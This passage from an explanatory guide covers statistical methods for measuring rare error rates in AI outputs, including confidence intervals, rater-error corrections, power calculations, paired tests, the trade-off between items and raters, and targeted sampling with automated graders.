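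Both papers accept the textbook method for evaluations with thousands of examples, though Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse there. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for a single system, and Bayesian intervals for comparisons and for questions that come in groups. Their Bayesian intervals start by treating all accuracies as equally likely. They found that such intervals can be too wide in small samples when the true values cluster in a narrow range, but for a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

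### Intervals for the difference between two systems

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap. This test is too strict. If each interval extends a distance h either side of its rate, the two stop overlapping only when the rates differ by 2h. But chance errors in two independent samples partly cancel, so their standard errors combine as

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

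where SE_A and SE_B are the two systems' standard errors (not sensitivities). The interval for the difference therefore extends only √2·h, or 1.41h, either side. If the rates differ by between 1.41h and 2h, the intervals overlap even though the data show a difference.

With few errors, it is better to build the interval for the difference from the two Wilson intervals. Robert Newcombe proposed this in 1998, and Bowyer and colleagues mention it as an improvement on the textbook method, although standard software libraries lack it. With L and U for the lower and upper Wilson limits, it is

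lower limit = (p_B − p_A) − √[(p_B − L_B)² + (U_A − p_A)²]

upper limit = (p_B − p_A) + √[(U_B − p_B)² + (p_A − L_A)²]

Suppose raters find seven errors in 200 outputs from system A and 19 in 200 from system B. The Wilson intervals for the two rates, 1.7–7.0% and 6.2–14.4%, overlap, but the interval for the 6.0-point difference runs from 1.1 to 11.2 points, so B is very probably worse. It is unclear how much worse, because a standard interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.2 to 6.3. "Nearly three times as many errors" would therefore be a poor summary.

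If B had 11 errors instead of 19, the difference would be 2.0 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 6.5, so B could be better, equal or much worse. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend can estimate the probability that B is worse. It draws many plausible error rates for each system from that system's beta distribution and counts how often B's rate is higher. This is about 82% of the time with 11 errors and would be about 99% with 19.

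When both systems answer the same questions, a *paired* comparison can be more precise, because some questions are hard for both. Miller gives the standard error as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·SE_A·SE_B·r)

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results. If each system makes seven errors in 200 and three of them are on the same questions, r is 0.41, and the standard error falls by about 23%. A team needs the results for each question to calculate this, so published totals aren't enough.

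### Items that share a prompt or a rater

All these intervals assume that the items are independent. Five answers to the same prompt usually aren't, since a prompt that leads a model astray once will often do so again. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much more alike two items from the same group are than two items from different groups. It is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if all items in a group have the same result. With m items per group, the variance of the rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

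design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size, as with repeated verdicts from one AI judge. Suppose the 200 outputs are five answers to each of 40 prompts, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 200 outputs give about as much information as 111 independent ones. With the rate still at 3.5%, using n = 111 in Wilson's formula widens the interval from 1.7–7.0% to 1.4–8.8%.

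Real design effects can be much larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to rewrite GSM8K questions with different names and numbers. Within templates, ρ was 0.74, so ten variants from each of ten templates have a design effect of 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On three other benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups multiplied the standard error by between 1.1 and 3.

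Qiu restored coverage to between 93% and 98% by estimating ρ from other questions and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect. Resampling the test's ten templates whole gave only 85% coverage, because ten templates give a poor estimate of how much templates vary. The model's errors were common in this experiment, but a study with seven errors could hardly estimate ρ, so it too would have to borrow a value from earlier data.

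Outputs read by the same rater also form a group. Suppose four people each read 50 of the 200 outputs, and their flag rates vary around 3.5% with a standard deviation of two percentage points because some are stricter than others. That corresponds to a ρ of 0.012, which gives a design effect of 1.6 with 50 outputs per rater. If the same four people read 2,000 outputs instead, the design effect would rise to 6.9, and the outputs would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones. The effective sample size could never exceed about 340, however many outputs these four people read. The team would do better to spread the work over more raters.

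An interval also depends on what the team wants to generalise to. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, keep the prompts fixed and ask how a model's answers would vary if it answered the same prompts again. With many answers per prompt, their intervals can be very narrow, but they give no information about prompts outside the test. Longjohn and colleagues also treat the judge's labels as given, so their intervals leave out rater error.

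### Adding uncertainty about the raters

The Rogan–Gladen correction for rater mistakes depends on three uncertain estimates: the observed rate, Se and f. Lang and Reiczigel (2014) published an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in all three. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to language models that act as raters.

Suppose a team has m₁ items that it knows to be faulty and m₀ that it knows to be clean. The method first adds a few invented results to each estimate, much as Wilson's interval does:

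- The observed rate becomes p = (x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84).
- Se becomes (faulty items flagged + 1)/(m₁ + 2).
- f becomes (clean items flagged + 1)/(m₀ + 2).

The corrected rate is π = (p − f)/(Se − f), as before. With V₁ = Se(1 − Se)/(m₁ + 2) and V₀ = f(1 − f)/(m₀ + 2), the 95% interval is

π + 7.68·[π·V₁ − (1 − π)·V₀] ± 1.96·√[p(1 − p)/(n + 3.84) + (1 − π)²·V₀ + π²·V₁] / (Se − f)

The first bracket shifts the centre slightly, and the method cuts off any part of the interval below 0% or above 100%. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the true rate is 2% and raters flag 4.7% of outputs, 90 of 100 known faulty items and 3% of known clean ones.

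| Outputs rated | Known clean items | 95% interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0–5.5% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0–5.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.4–3.9% |

Rating 100 times as many outputs barely narrows the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about f. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing the checking effort. In this example, the rule means checking about 11 clean items for every faulty one.

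In their simulations of a judge with Se = 0.90 and f = 0.30, the intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. On real comparisons between chatbots, the intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can be useful for a win rate near 50%, but not for an error rate of 2%. The method also assumes that the judge has the same Se and f on the known items as on the outputs being measured, and that the human labels are correct.

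### What to print in a table of rare errors

Miller recommends printing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error beside each score. For rare errors, the raw count is more useful than the standard error, which invites readers to calculate the textbook interval. A table should also state the counting rule. The DeepMind row that reads 3.5 (0.5–6.5) could look like this, assuming exactly 200 solutions:

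| Counting rule | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the solution | 1 of 200 solutions | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% |
| Average of the two ratings | 14 of 400 judgements | 3.5% | 2.0–5.9% |
| At least one rater flags the solution | 13 of 200 solutions | 6.5% | 3.8–10.8% |

The middle row accounts for the correlation of 0.11 between two ratings of the same solution. This gives a design effect of 1.11, so the 400 judgements provide about as much information as 360 independent ones. None of the rows accounts for some raters being stricter than others, so the table should also give the number of raters and how many solutions each one read. If the team corrects the rate for rater error, it should also report how many known clean and known faulty items the raters judged, and how many of each they flagged.

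## How many items and raters are needed to detect a difference?

A confidence interval shows how precise a finished study was. Before paying raters, a team should also check that its planned study is large enough. The *power* of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. "Detects" usually means that a test gives a significant result at the 5% level, which would happen by chance in 5% of studies comparing two equally good systems. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power.

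### How many items a halving takes

Suppose raters make no mistakes and read n outputs from each of two systems, whose true error rates are π_A and π_B. From study to study, the observed difference varies around the true difference, δ = π_A − π_B, with

standard error = √{[π_A(1 − π_A) + π_B(1 − π_B)] / n}

The result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of studies, the observed difference is larger than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. Power therefore reaches 80% when δ − 0.84 standard errors equals 1.96 standard errors, which means that δ has to be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

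n = 7.85 × [π_A(1 − π_A) + π_B(1 − π_B)] / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding.

| True error rates | Items needed per system |
|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

The three studies differ in size by a factor of 40, but each would contain about 70 errors in total. For rare errors, the formula reduces to

total errors needed ≈ 7.85 × [(π_A + π_B) / (π_A − π_B)]²

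so the ratio of the two rates determines how many errors the team has to find, and their rarity determines how many items it has to read to find them. Smaller improvements are much more expensive. Detecting a fall of a quarter, from 4% to 3%, takes about 5,300 items per system, and telling apart the two lowest rates in DeepMind's table, 3.4% and 3.5%, would take hundreds of thousands.

Based on an example with a difference of three percentage points, Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. With 1,000 items per system, a study would have about 75% power to detect a fall in the error rate from 4% to 2%, but only about 25% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With 200 items per system, the power to detect the fall from 4% to 2% would be about 20%.

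Low power also means that significant results tend to overestimate the true difference. With 200 items per system and true rates of 4% and 2%, the observed difference must be at least about 3.3 points to be significant. Studies that reach significance would report an average difference of about 4.3 points, more than twice the true difference of 2.0. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn that if researchers publish only significant results from small studies, published differences will be systematically too large.

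### The cost of rater mistakes

Rater mistakes shrink the observed difference between systems from δ to (Se − f)·δ, where Se is the share of errors raters catch and f is the share of clean items they wrongly flag. Wrong flags also add noise. If raters catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of clean items, true error rates of 4% and 2% become observed rates of 5.1% and 3.6%. With the observed rates in the formula, the number of items needed per system rises from 1,140 to about 2,700.

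The next table extends this to rarer errors. Its last column gives the requirement if an item counts as an error only when two raters both flag it, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| True error rates | Perfect raters | One rater, Se = 0.80, f = 0.02 | Two such raters must both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 26,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 2.1 million | 135,000 |

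The second rater needs to read only the items that the first rater flagged, because the others can't get two flags. In the first row, that would be about 80 items per system, bringing the total to about 1,900 judgements per system, compared with 2,700 for a single rater. The saving would be smaller if both raters needlessly flagged the same items, and the rule could still favour a system whose errors are hard to see.

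Misclassification can also increase the sample size needed in medical studies. For a genetic study of Alzheimer's disease, *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors* calculates that 95% power requires 484 patients with no misclassification and 10,187 when both misclassification rates are 15%.

Measurement error reduces power much less when the outcome is common. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a trial with 2,512 patients, in which about a third of the comparison group were expected to have the outcome. With perfect measurement, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the detectable difference rose but stayed under 10 points. For a rare error, a study with that sample size and measurement accuracy would detect even a fall from 4% to zero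 only about 30% of the time.

### Giving both systems the same questions

The calculations so far assume that the two systems answer different questions. In a paired comparison, both systems answer the same questions, and only the questions that exactly one system gets wrong give information about which is better. If the systems are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to count against A or B.

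*McNemar's test* checks whether the split is too uneven for coin flips. With n_A questions that only A gets wrong and n_B that only B gets wrong, it calculates

(n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84, which is 1.96².

Suppose A fails 40 of 1,000 questions and B fails 20, including 10 that A also fails. Then n_A = 30, n_B = 10, and the statistic is 20² / 40 = 10, with a p-value of about 0.002. If A and B had failed 40 and 20 questions on separate sets of 1,000, the p-value would have been about 0.009.

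When only a few questions separate the systems, it is better to calculate the coin-flip probabilities exactly. Five questions that all count against A give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. So if fewer than six questions separate the systems, the test can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level, however many questions they answered.

The sample size for a paired study depends on d, the share of questions that exactly one system gets wrong:

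n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a difference between system A, with a true error rate of 4%, and system B, with a rate of 2%, requires 1,140 questions if their errors overlap only by chance. The number falls to about 780 if both systems fail the same 1% of questions, and to about 385 if A fails every question that B fails.

Card and colleagues give an example in which a new model is two percentage points more accurate than an old one and the two have the same outcome on 90% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is only about 25%, and significant results would exaggerate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. About 2,000 questions would raise the power to nearly 80%. If the models had the same outcome on 97.5% of questions, 500 would be enough.

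Pairing helps little if the systems' errors are random. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the difficulty of the questions and a part from chance in a model's answers, and only the first can be correlated between two models. If each model has a small chance of error on every question, their errors will seldom coincide. Pairing helps much more when both models misread the same ambiguous prompts.

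Rater mistakes also reduce the benefit of pairing, because false flags on one system's outputs may not coincide with flags on the other's. In the example where both systems fail the same 1% of questions, pairing reduces the number of items needed by 32% if raters are perfect. If Se = 0.80, f = 0.02 and mistakes are independent, the reduction is less than 14%.

Trace errors raise another difficulty because DeepMind's raters read only solutions with a correct final answer, and two models don't answer exactly the same problems correctly. A paired comparison would have to keep only the problems that both models got right, and those may be easier than average. It would measure a slightly different trace error rate from the published one.

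Still, pairing usually adds no work or expense, so there is seldom a reason to avoid it. But a team shouldn't count on it to greatly reduce the sample size they need.

### A second rater or a new item?

A team that can afford 400 judgements per system could have one person read each of 400 outputs or two people read each of 200. Suppose the team wants the average rate at which raters flag outputs. For each output, let q be the probability that a randomly chosen rater flags it. The average of K independent ratings of that output has a variance of q(1 − q)/K. The outputs themselves also differ in q, so for N outputs

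variance of the mean rating = [variance of q + average of q(1 − q) / K] / N

More raters reduce only the second term inside the brackets, while more items reduce both. If p is the overall flag rate and ρ is the correlation between two raters' flags on the same item, the formula becomes

variance = p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)·ρ] / (N·K)

The factor in square brackets is the design effect again, here with ratings grouped by item. For a fixed number of judgements, N·K, the variance is lowest when each output is rated once (K = 1). With ρ = 0.34, close to the kappa that Uesato and colleagues reported, rating every output a second time lowers the variance by 33%, while rating the same number of new outputs once each lowers it by 50%.

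New items are therefore the better purchase if they are free. If each costs as much to obtain as c judgements, a second rater is worth more when

c > 2ρ / (1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.34, the threshold is about the cost of one judgement. A language model can write another arithmetic solution for almost nothing, but a scenario that a specialist has to invent could easily cost more than a rating. A second rater is also the only option when there are no more items, for instance if the team is studying every complaint that users filed in a month. As the earlier table shows, a second rater who confirms flags can help far more than this formula implies, because requiring both raters to flag an item lowers f as well as the variance.

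The formula also leaves out differences in strictness between raters. If the same K people read all N items, these add

variance of strictness / K

however many items they read. The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 judgements, with ρ = 0.34 and, as in the earlier example of four raters, a flag rate of 3.5% that varies between raters with a standard deviation of two points.

| Who reads what | Standard error of the flag rate |
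|---|---|
| One person reads 1,000 items | 2.1 points |
| Five people read the same 200 items | 1.3 points |
| Fifty people read 20 different items each | 0.6 points |

The last design has one rater per item and by far the lowest standard error, so the study requires many raters overall, but not necessarily many per item. When comparing two systems, having the same people rate both also removes much of the error from differences in strictness, because a strict rater is strict with both.

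Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested these choices on machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems for 181 documents, and three translators rated every output. Riley and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then measured how often significant differences in one study had the same direction in another.

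Riley and colleagues found that rating each output once gave consistently more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. For English–German, having the same translator judge every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs to translators at random. They caution that they used expert raters and studied only the ranking of systems, not the absolute quality of any one system.

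A similar result holds for training data. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) shows that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, if the workers are good enough.

### Simulations that favour many raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion for tasks on which people disagree. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they simulated comparisons between two models that predict how people will rate something, such as how toxic a comment is.

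One simulation used a statistical model, fitted to real ratings, to generate ratings from a large pool of people. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and model B drew from a slightly distorted one. A good test should therefore show that A is better than B.

For many measures of performance, five to ten responses per item were too few to detect a difference between models. When the measure was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. Another measure, the number of items on which model A came closer to the human mean than model B, benefited more from extra items.

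*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) held the total number of ratings fixed at values from 100 to 50,000 and varied the number per item from 1 to 500. The table gives the smallest total that produced a significant result when 30% of model B's answer distribution was noise, with the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value. "Majority label" is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. "Full distribution" compares the share of human answers in each category with the share of model answers.

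| Dataset | Majority label: budget, ratings per item | Full distribution: budget, ratings per item |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000, 1 per item | 500, 80 per item |
| Toxic comments | 2,500, 1 per item | 1,000, 120 per item |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500, 2 per item | 1,000, 140 per item |

As Korn and Welty put it in their summary for a wider audience, the metric dictates the strategy.

Both studies treated the ratings of different items as unrelated, although the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real raters together with their ratings across items. When the metric was the average distance between the models' and people's label shares, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES. On the toxicity data, where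 the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, it rose from 9 to 20, and the smallest sufficient budget doubled from 500 to 1,000. Differences in raters' strictness explain much of this, because they cause the part of the variance that can't be removed by having the same people rate more items.

For the majority label, the best number of ratings per item stayed at 40 on DICES and at 1 on the toxicity data, though the budget needed for the toxicity data rose from 500 to 2,500. The figure of 100 is also less exact than it looks, because it was the largest number the team tried.

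### Why the advice differs

The studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. Some average flags over many items to get a rate, so a rating that is too harsh on one item tends to cancel one that is too lenient on another. Others measure how far a model is from human opinion on each item. Those distances are all positive, so chance errors add up.

Suppose 30% of people would flag an output, and a model predicts exactly 30%. With three raters, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and it differs from the model's prediction by about 21 points on average. With 100 raters, the average gap is about four points. Adding items doesn't remove this gap, which can hide a real difference between a good model and a slightly worse one.

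To measure the rate of clear-cut errors, such as false steps in arithmetic, it is better to rate more items than to collect more ratings per item. With 80 ratings per item, a budget of 500 ratings covers only about six conversations, which would probably contain no errors if the error rate were 2%. Many raters per item make sense for the minority rate defined earlier, but a study of that rate also needs enough outputs to find the rare ones.

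The best design also depends on the statistical goal. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of ratings per item for the full distribution on DICES fell from 80 to 7. A team that mainly wants to know how large a difference is may therefore need a different design from one that wants to know whether a difference exists.

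### Simulating a study before running it

No single formula covers rater mistakes, grouped prompts, unequal strictness and a majority vote all at once. A computer can simulate the whole study instead, which is the general method that Card and colleagues recommend. For rare errors judged by people, it could work like this:

1. Choose the two true error rates. The difference should be the smallest one that would matter to a decision, even if the team hopes for a larger one.
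2. Generate the items in the groups that the real study will use. If a model will answer each prompt five times, give each prompt its own probability of error, so that answers to the same prompt resemble each other.
3. Generate the flags. Give each rater a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, let these vary between raters, and let the raters share some mistakes.
4. Combine the flags with the planned counting rule.
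5. Run the planned test, and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
6. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

The team should then run the simulation again with equal true rates. If much more than 5% of these runs are significant, the planned test gives too many false positives, perhaps because it ignores the grouping of the items. The team can also let f differ between the systems in this second run to see how easily unequal treatment by the raters could create an apparent difference.

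The rough calculation in the table below shows how much the assumptions matter. It uses the normal approximation for a study with 1,000 items per system and true rates of 4% and 2%.

| Assumptions | Power |
|---|---|
| Perfect raters, independent items | 75% |
| One rater per item, Se = 0.80, f = 0.02 | 40% |
| The same raters, with five answers per prompt and a design effect of 1.8 | 25% |

Under the last set of assumptions, the team would need about 4,800 items per system for 80% power.

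The hardest part is choosing realistic inputs. A pilot study can roughly estimate the flag rate and how often raters disagree, but it will usually be too small to estimate f precisely, so the team should try several values of f. Published standard errors can also mislead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found those from typical language-model evaluations to be 40–60% too small. A team that used them to plan a study would choose a sample between about a third and a sixth of the size it needs.

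*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates the power of a comparison between two models, either with a formula or by simulating questions that are hard for both. The library also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters in a study like DeepMind's, where ten models form 45 pairs.

Many studies of human ratings would have benefited from such a check. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons, from papers at a 2019 language-processing conference, in which people rated outputs on a numerical scale. In 69% of them, raters judged 100 items or fewer. Simulations based on several large datasets suggested that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, would usually be underpowered unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale.

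### Power calculated afterwards

Researchers sometimes calculate power after a study by treating the observed difference as the true one. This "observed power" adds no information, because it depends only on the p-value. If the observed difference is z standard errors from zero, observed power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − z. A p-value of 0.05 therefore gives 50%, and a non-significant result gives less.

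In the earlier example of 11 errors against seven, in 200 outputs each, the difference is about one standard error from zero, and the observed power is about 16%. Using that low power to argue that the study missed a real difference would be circular, since the power is low only because the observed difference was small compared with its standard error. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows which differences remain plausible. Power is still worth calculating afterwards for a difference that the researchers chose without looking at the result. For example, a study of this size would detect a fall from 4% to 2% only about one time in five.

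## Can targeted sampling and automated graders reduce the human labels needed?

Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 0.5% error rate takes about 4,700 outputs per system even with perfect raters, and nearly all of those outputs contain no errors. In good conditions, a program that directs raters to likely errors can cut the number of outputs they need to read to about a quarter. This reduction disappears if the program misses half of the errors, or if raters wrongly flag one error-free output in a hundred.

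### Reading more of the suspicious outputs

In *stratified sampling*, a team splits the outputs into groups, samples each group at its own rate, and then weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all outputs. If a classifier has marked some outputs as suspicious, there are two groups:

estimated error rate = W_m·p_m + W_u·p_u

W_m and W_u are the shares of outputs that are marked and unmarked, and p_m and p_u are the error rates people find in the samples from each. The weights undo the over-sampling, so the estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is. A bad classifier only makes it less precise. With n_m and n_u labels in the two groups,

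variance = W_m²·p_m(1 − p_m)/n_m + W_u²·p_u(1 − p_u)/n_u

Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and the classifier flags 5% of outputs, which together contain 90% of the errors. Then 18% of the flagged outputs contain an error, compared with about 0.1% of the unflagged ones. The table assumes that human raters make no mistakes.

| How the team spends 1,000 labels | Standard error | Random labels with the same precision |
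|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.31 points | 1,000 |
| 500 marked, 500 unmarked | 0.16 points | 3,800 |
| 900 marked, 100 unmarked | 0.31 points | 1,000 |

The equal split halves the standard error, which would take almost four times as many labels with random sampling. The best possible split, about 380 marked and 620 unmarked, would hardly improve on it. Labeling almost only marked outputs is no better than ignoring the classifier, because the team then knows too little about the other 95%. The gain also depends on how many of the errors the classifier marks. If the marked outputs contained only half of the errors, the equal split would be exactly as precise as random sampling.

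### False flags among the unmarked outputs

In the equal split, people find about 90 errors among the 500 marked outputs, and each adds 0.01 percentage points to the estimated rate. Each error found among the 500 unmarked outputs adds 0.95/500, or 0.19 points. The unmarked sample most often contains no errors (59% of the time) or one (31%), so the estimate is usually near 0.9% or 1.1%.

A false flag on an unmarked output also adds 0.19 points, a fifth of the true rate. Raters who wrongly flag 3% of clean outputs would flag 15 of the 500 and add 2.9 points. Random sampling has almost the same bias, but targeting makes the estimate noisier. If these raters catch 90% of errors, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.74 points with the equal split and 0.61 with random sampling. Targeting no longer reduces the noise once raters wrongly flag about 0.8% of clean outputs, and few rating teams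 could show that they stay below that rate.

The targeted queue may change how raters judge, since errors now make up 9% of what they read instead of 1%. They may miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms, as happened in the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, and false alarms are the most harmful mistakes in this design.

The simplest remedy is to have an expert reread every output that raters flagged, about 110 of the 1,000, without knowing which ones the classifier marked. If the expert rejected all the false flags, the standard error would fall back to about 0.15 points, but the estimate would average 0.9% because nobody would reread the errors that raters missed.

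### Pinterest's daily sample

A team doesn't have to sort outputs into two groups. In *weighted sampling*, every item gets its own chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest has done this daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Existing safety models give each post a risk score, and the post's weight is

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

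The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the selection. The small constant ε keeps every post that anyone saw in the running, and posts without a score get a stand-in such as the day's median. Dividing a post's weight by the sum of all weights gives p, its chance of being picked in any one draw. The estimate is then

estimated rate = Σ(views × violation / p) / Σ(views / p)

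where the sums run over the sampled posts and violation is 1 or 0. Pinterest uses ν = 1 and γ = 1, in which case the views cancel and each post counts in proportion to 1/(score + ε). A post with a risk score of 0.9 counts about a ninth as much as one with a score of 0.1. The scores never serve as labels; a language model supplies those, for between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in typical configurations.

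In three policy areas, this design found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation in the same paper, with 10,000 labels and violations in 0.5% of posts, raising γ from 0 (no risk scores) to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, about as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would. At γ = 2 the interval shrank by another 15% or so. At γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, which is clearly wider than with no risk scores.

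Pinterest watches for this with an effective sample size,

effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa², with a = views / p

which falls when a few posts carry most of the weight. It was 8% of the labels at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. The figure needs careful reading, because it ignores the benefit of finding more violations. For the equal split above it would be about 550, although that design is as precise as 3,800 random labels. It is a fair guide to anything the risk score can't predict, such as needless flags scattered evenly over clean outputs. That is why a design that looks excellent on paper does so badly with careless raters.

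Pinterest corrects for labelling errors when f reaches about a tenth of the observed rate, or when checks against human labels show a bias close to the smallest change the company wants to detect. If the rate suddenly jumps, the system labels the same posts again, and experts review the violations that moved the estimate most.

### Errors the classifier doesn't expect

Weighted estimates are right on average, but when errors are rare, their 95% intervals can contain the true rate much less often than they should. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several sampling methods on 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Each method used the true status of 2.5% of the transactions. Three methods chose those transactions using a model's predictions, and their 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in 63%, 65% and 82% of trials. With random selection,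 the intervals contained it in 92% of trials.

The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these frauds caused the problem. A sample that includes none of them gives a rate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, because it contains no evidence of the frauds it missed. This happened even though the methods chose partly at random, giving every transaction some chance of selection.

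The equal split has the same weakness. If people find 90 errors among the marked outputs and none among the unmarked, the textbook interval runs from 0.7% to 1.1% because it treats the error rate among unmarked outputs as exactly zero. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of them could be faulty, so the overall rate could be about 1.5%. A team should report that upper limit separately.

### Failure rates near one in 100,000

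Estimating an error rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth as large would take about ten million random questions, which is expensive even without human raters. At rates this low, there may be no classifier to identify the questions likely to produce errors. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a program learn which questions those were from the failures themselves.

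They turned GSM8K problems into templates, each with around 100,000 variants that differ in names and numbers. The program samples some variants, records which values appear in the failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds it estimates

failure rate = (1/N)·Σ failure × P(question) / Q(question)

where P is a question's probability under random sampling and Q its probability under the learned sampling. Q has to give some chance to every question the model could fail. To guarantee this, Kim and colleagues mixed between 10% and 50% of ordinary random sampling into Q. With 10%, no failure can count for more than ten.

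The method assumes that failures cluster on a few inputs and that single values identify those inputs, which was often true. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came from variants in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. For one template and model, random sampling needed 156 times as many answers as the program, but the ratio was often only one to five. The program had almost no advantage on a template where the model failed 2.6% of the time. These figures are for majority votes over up to 24 attempts, which filter out random slips and leave the consistent failures. Single answers fail less predictably, so the program's advantage would be smaller for them.

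"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but the precise estimates are mostly for failure rates 10 to 100 times higher (0.01–0.1%). Where a model never failed in a million samples, the result was only an upper bound. The program also needs at least one failure before it can learn anything. All the answers were scored with an answer key, and even the smallest runs needed 5,000 scored answers, which is a lot for people to read. Templates have no obvious counterpart for open-ended conversations.

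### Combining automated grades with human labels

A team can also have a program grade every output and use human raters to measure how often its grades are wrong. One method is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the grader's measured Se and f.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips Se and f. People label a random sample of the graded outputs, and the team adds the average gap between human and grader:

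error rate = ḡ + average of (h − g) over the labelled outputs

where ḡ is the share of all outputs that the grader flags, and h and g are 1 if the human or the grader flags a given output and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a grader with Se = 0.90 and f = 0.03 flags 3.9% of 100,000 outputs, and the true error rate is 1%. People label 1,000 of the outputs and find ten errors, while the grader flags 39 of the same 1,000. The human rate minus the grader's rate is (10 − 39)/1,000, or −2.9 points, so the estimated error rate is 3.9 − 2.9 = 1.0%.

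That is correct, but the team could have got 1.0% from the ten errors in 1,000 without any grader, and with less uncertainty. The grader's needless flags add more noise than its 100,000 grades remove. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

error rate = h̄ + λ·(ḡ − ḡ_labelled)

Here h̄ is the human error rate in the labelled sample and ḡ_labelled is the grader's flag rate in the same sample. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and λ = 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ never does worse than human labels alone. The best value depends on how closely the grader follows the human labels. In the example it is 0.23, though a team could only estimate it roughly from a sample with ten errors.

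| What the team does with 1,000 correct human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Uses them alone | 0.31 points |
| Corrects the grader with measured Se and f | 0.63 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.55 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.28 points |
| Labels 500 outputs the grader flagged and 500 it didn't | 0.16 points |

The last row uses the same grader to classify items for stratified sampling. When errors are rare, a grader is apparently much more useful for choosing what people read than for adjusting the result afterwards.

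### Bias and interval width

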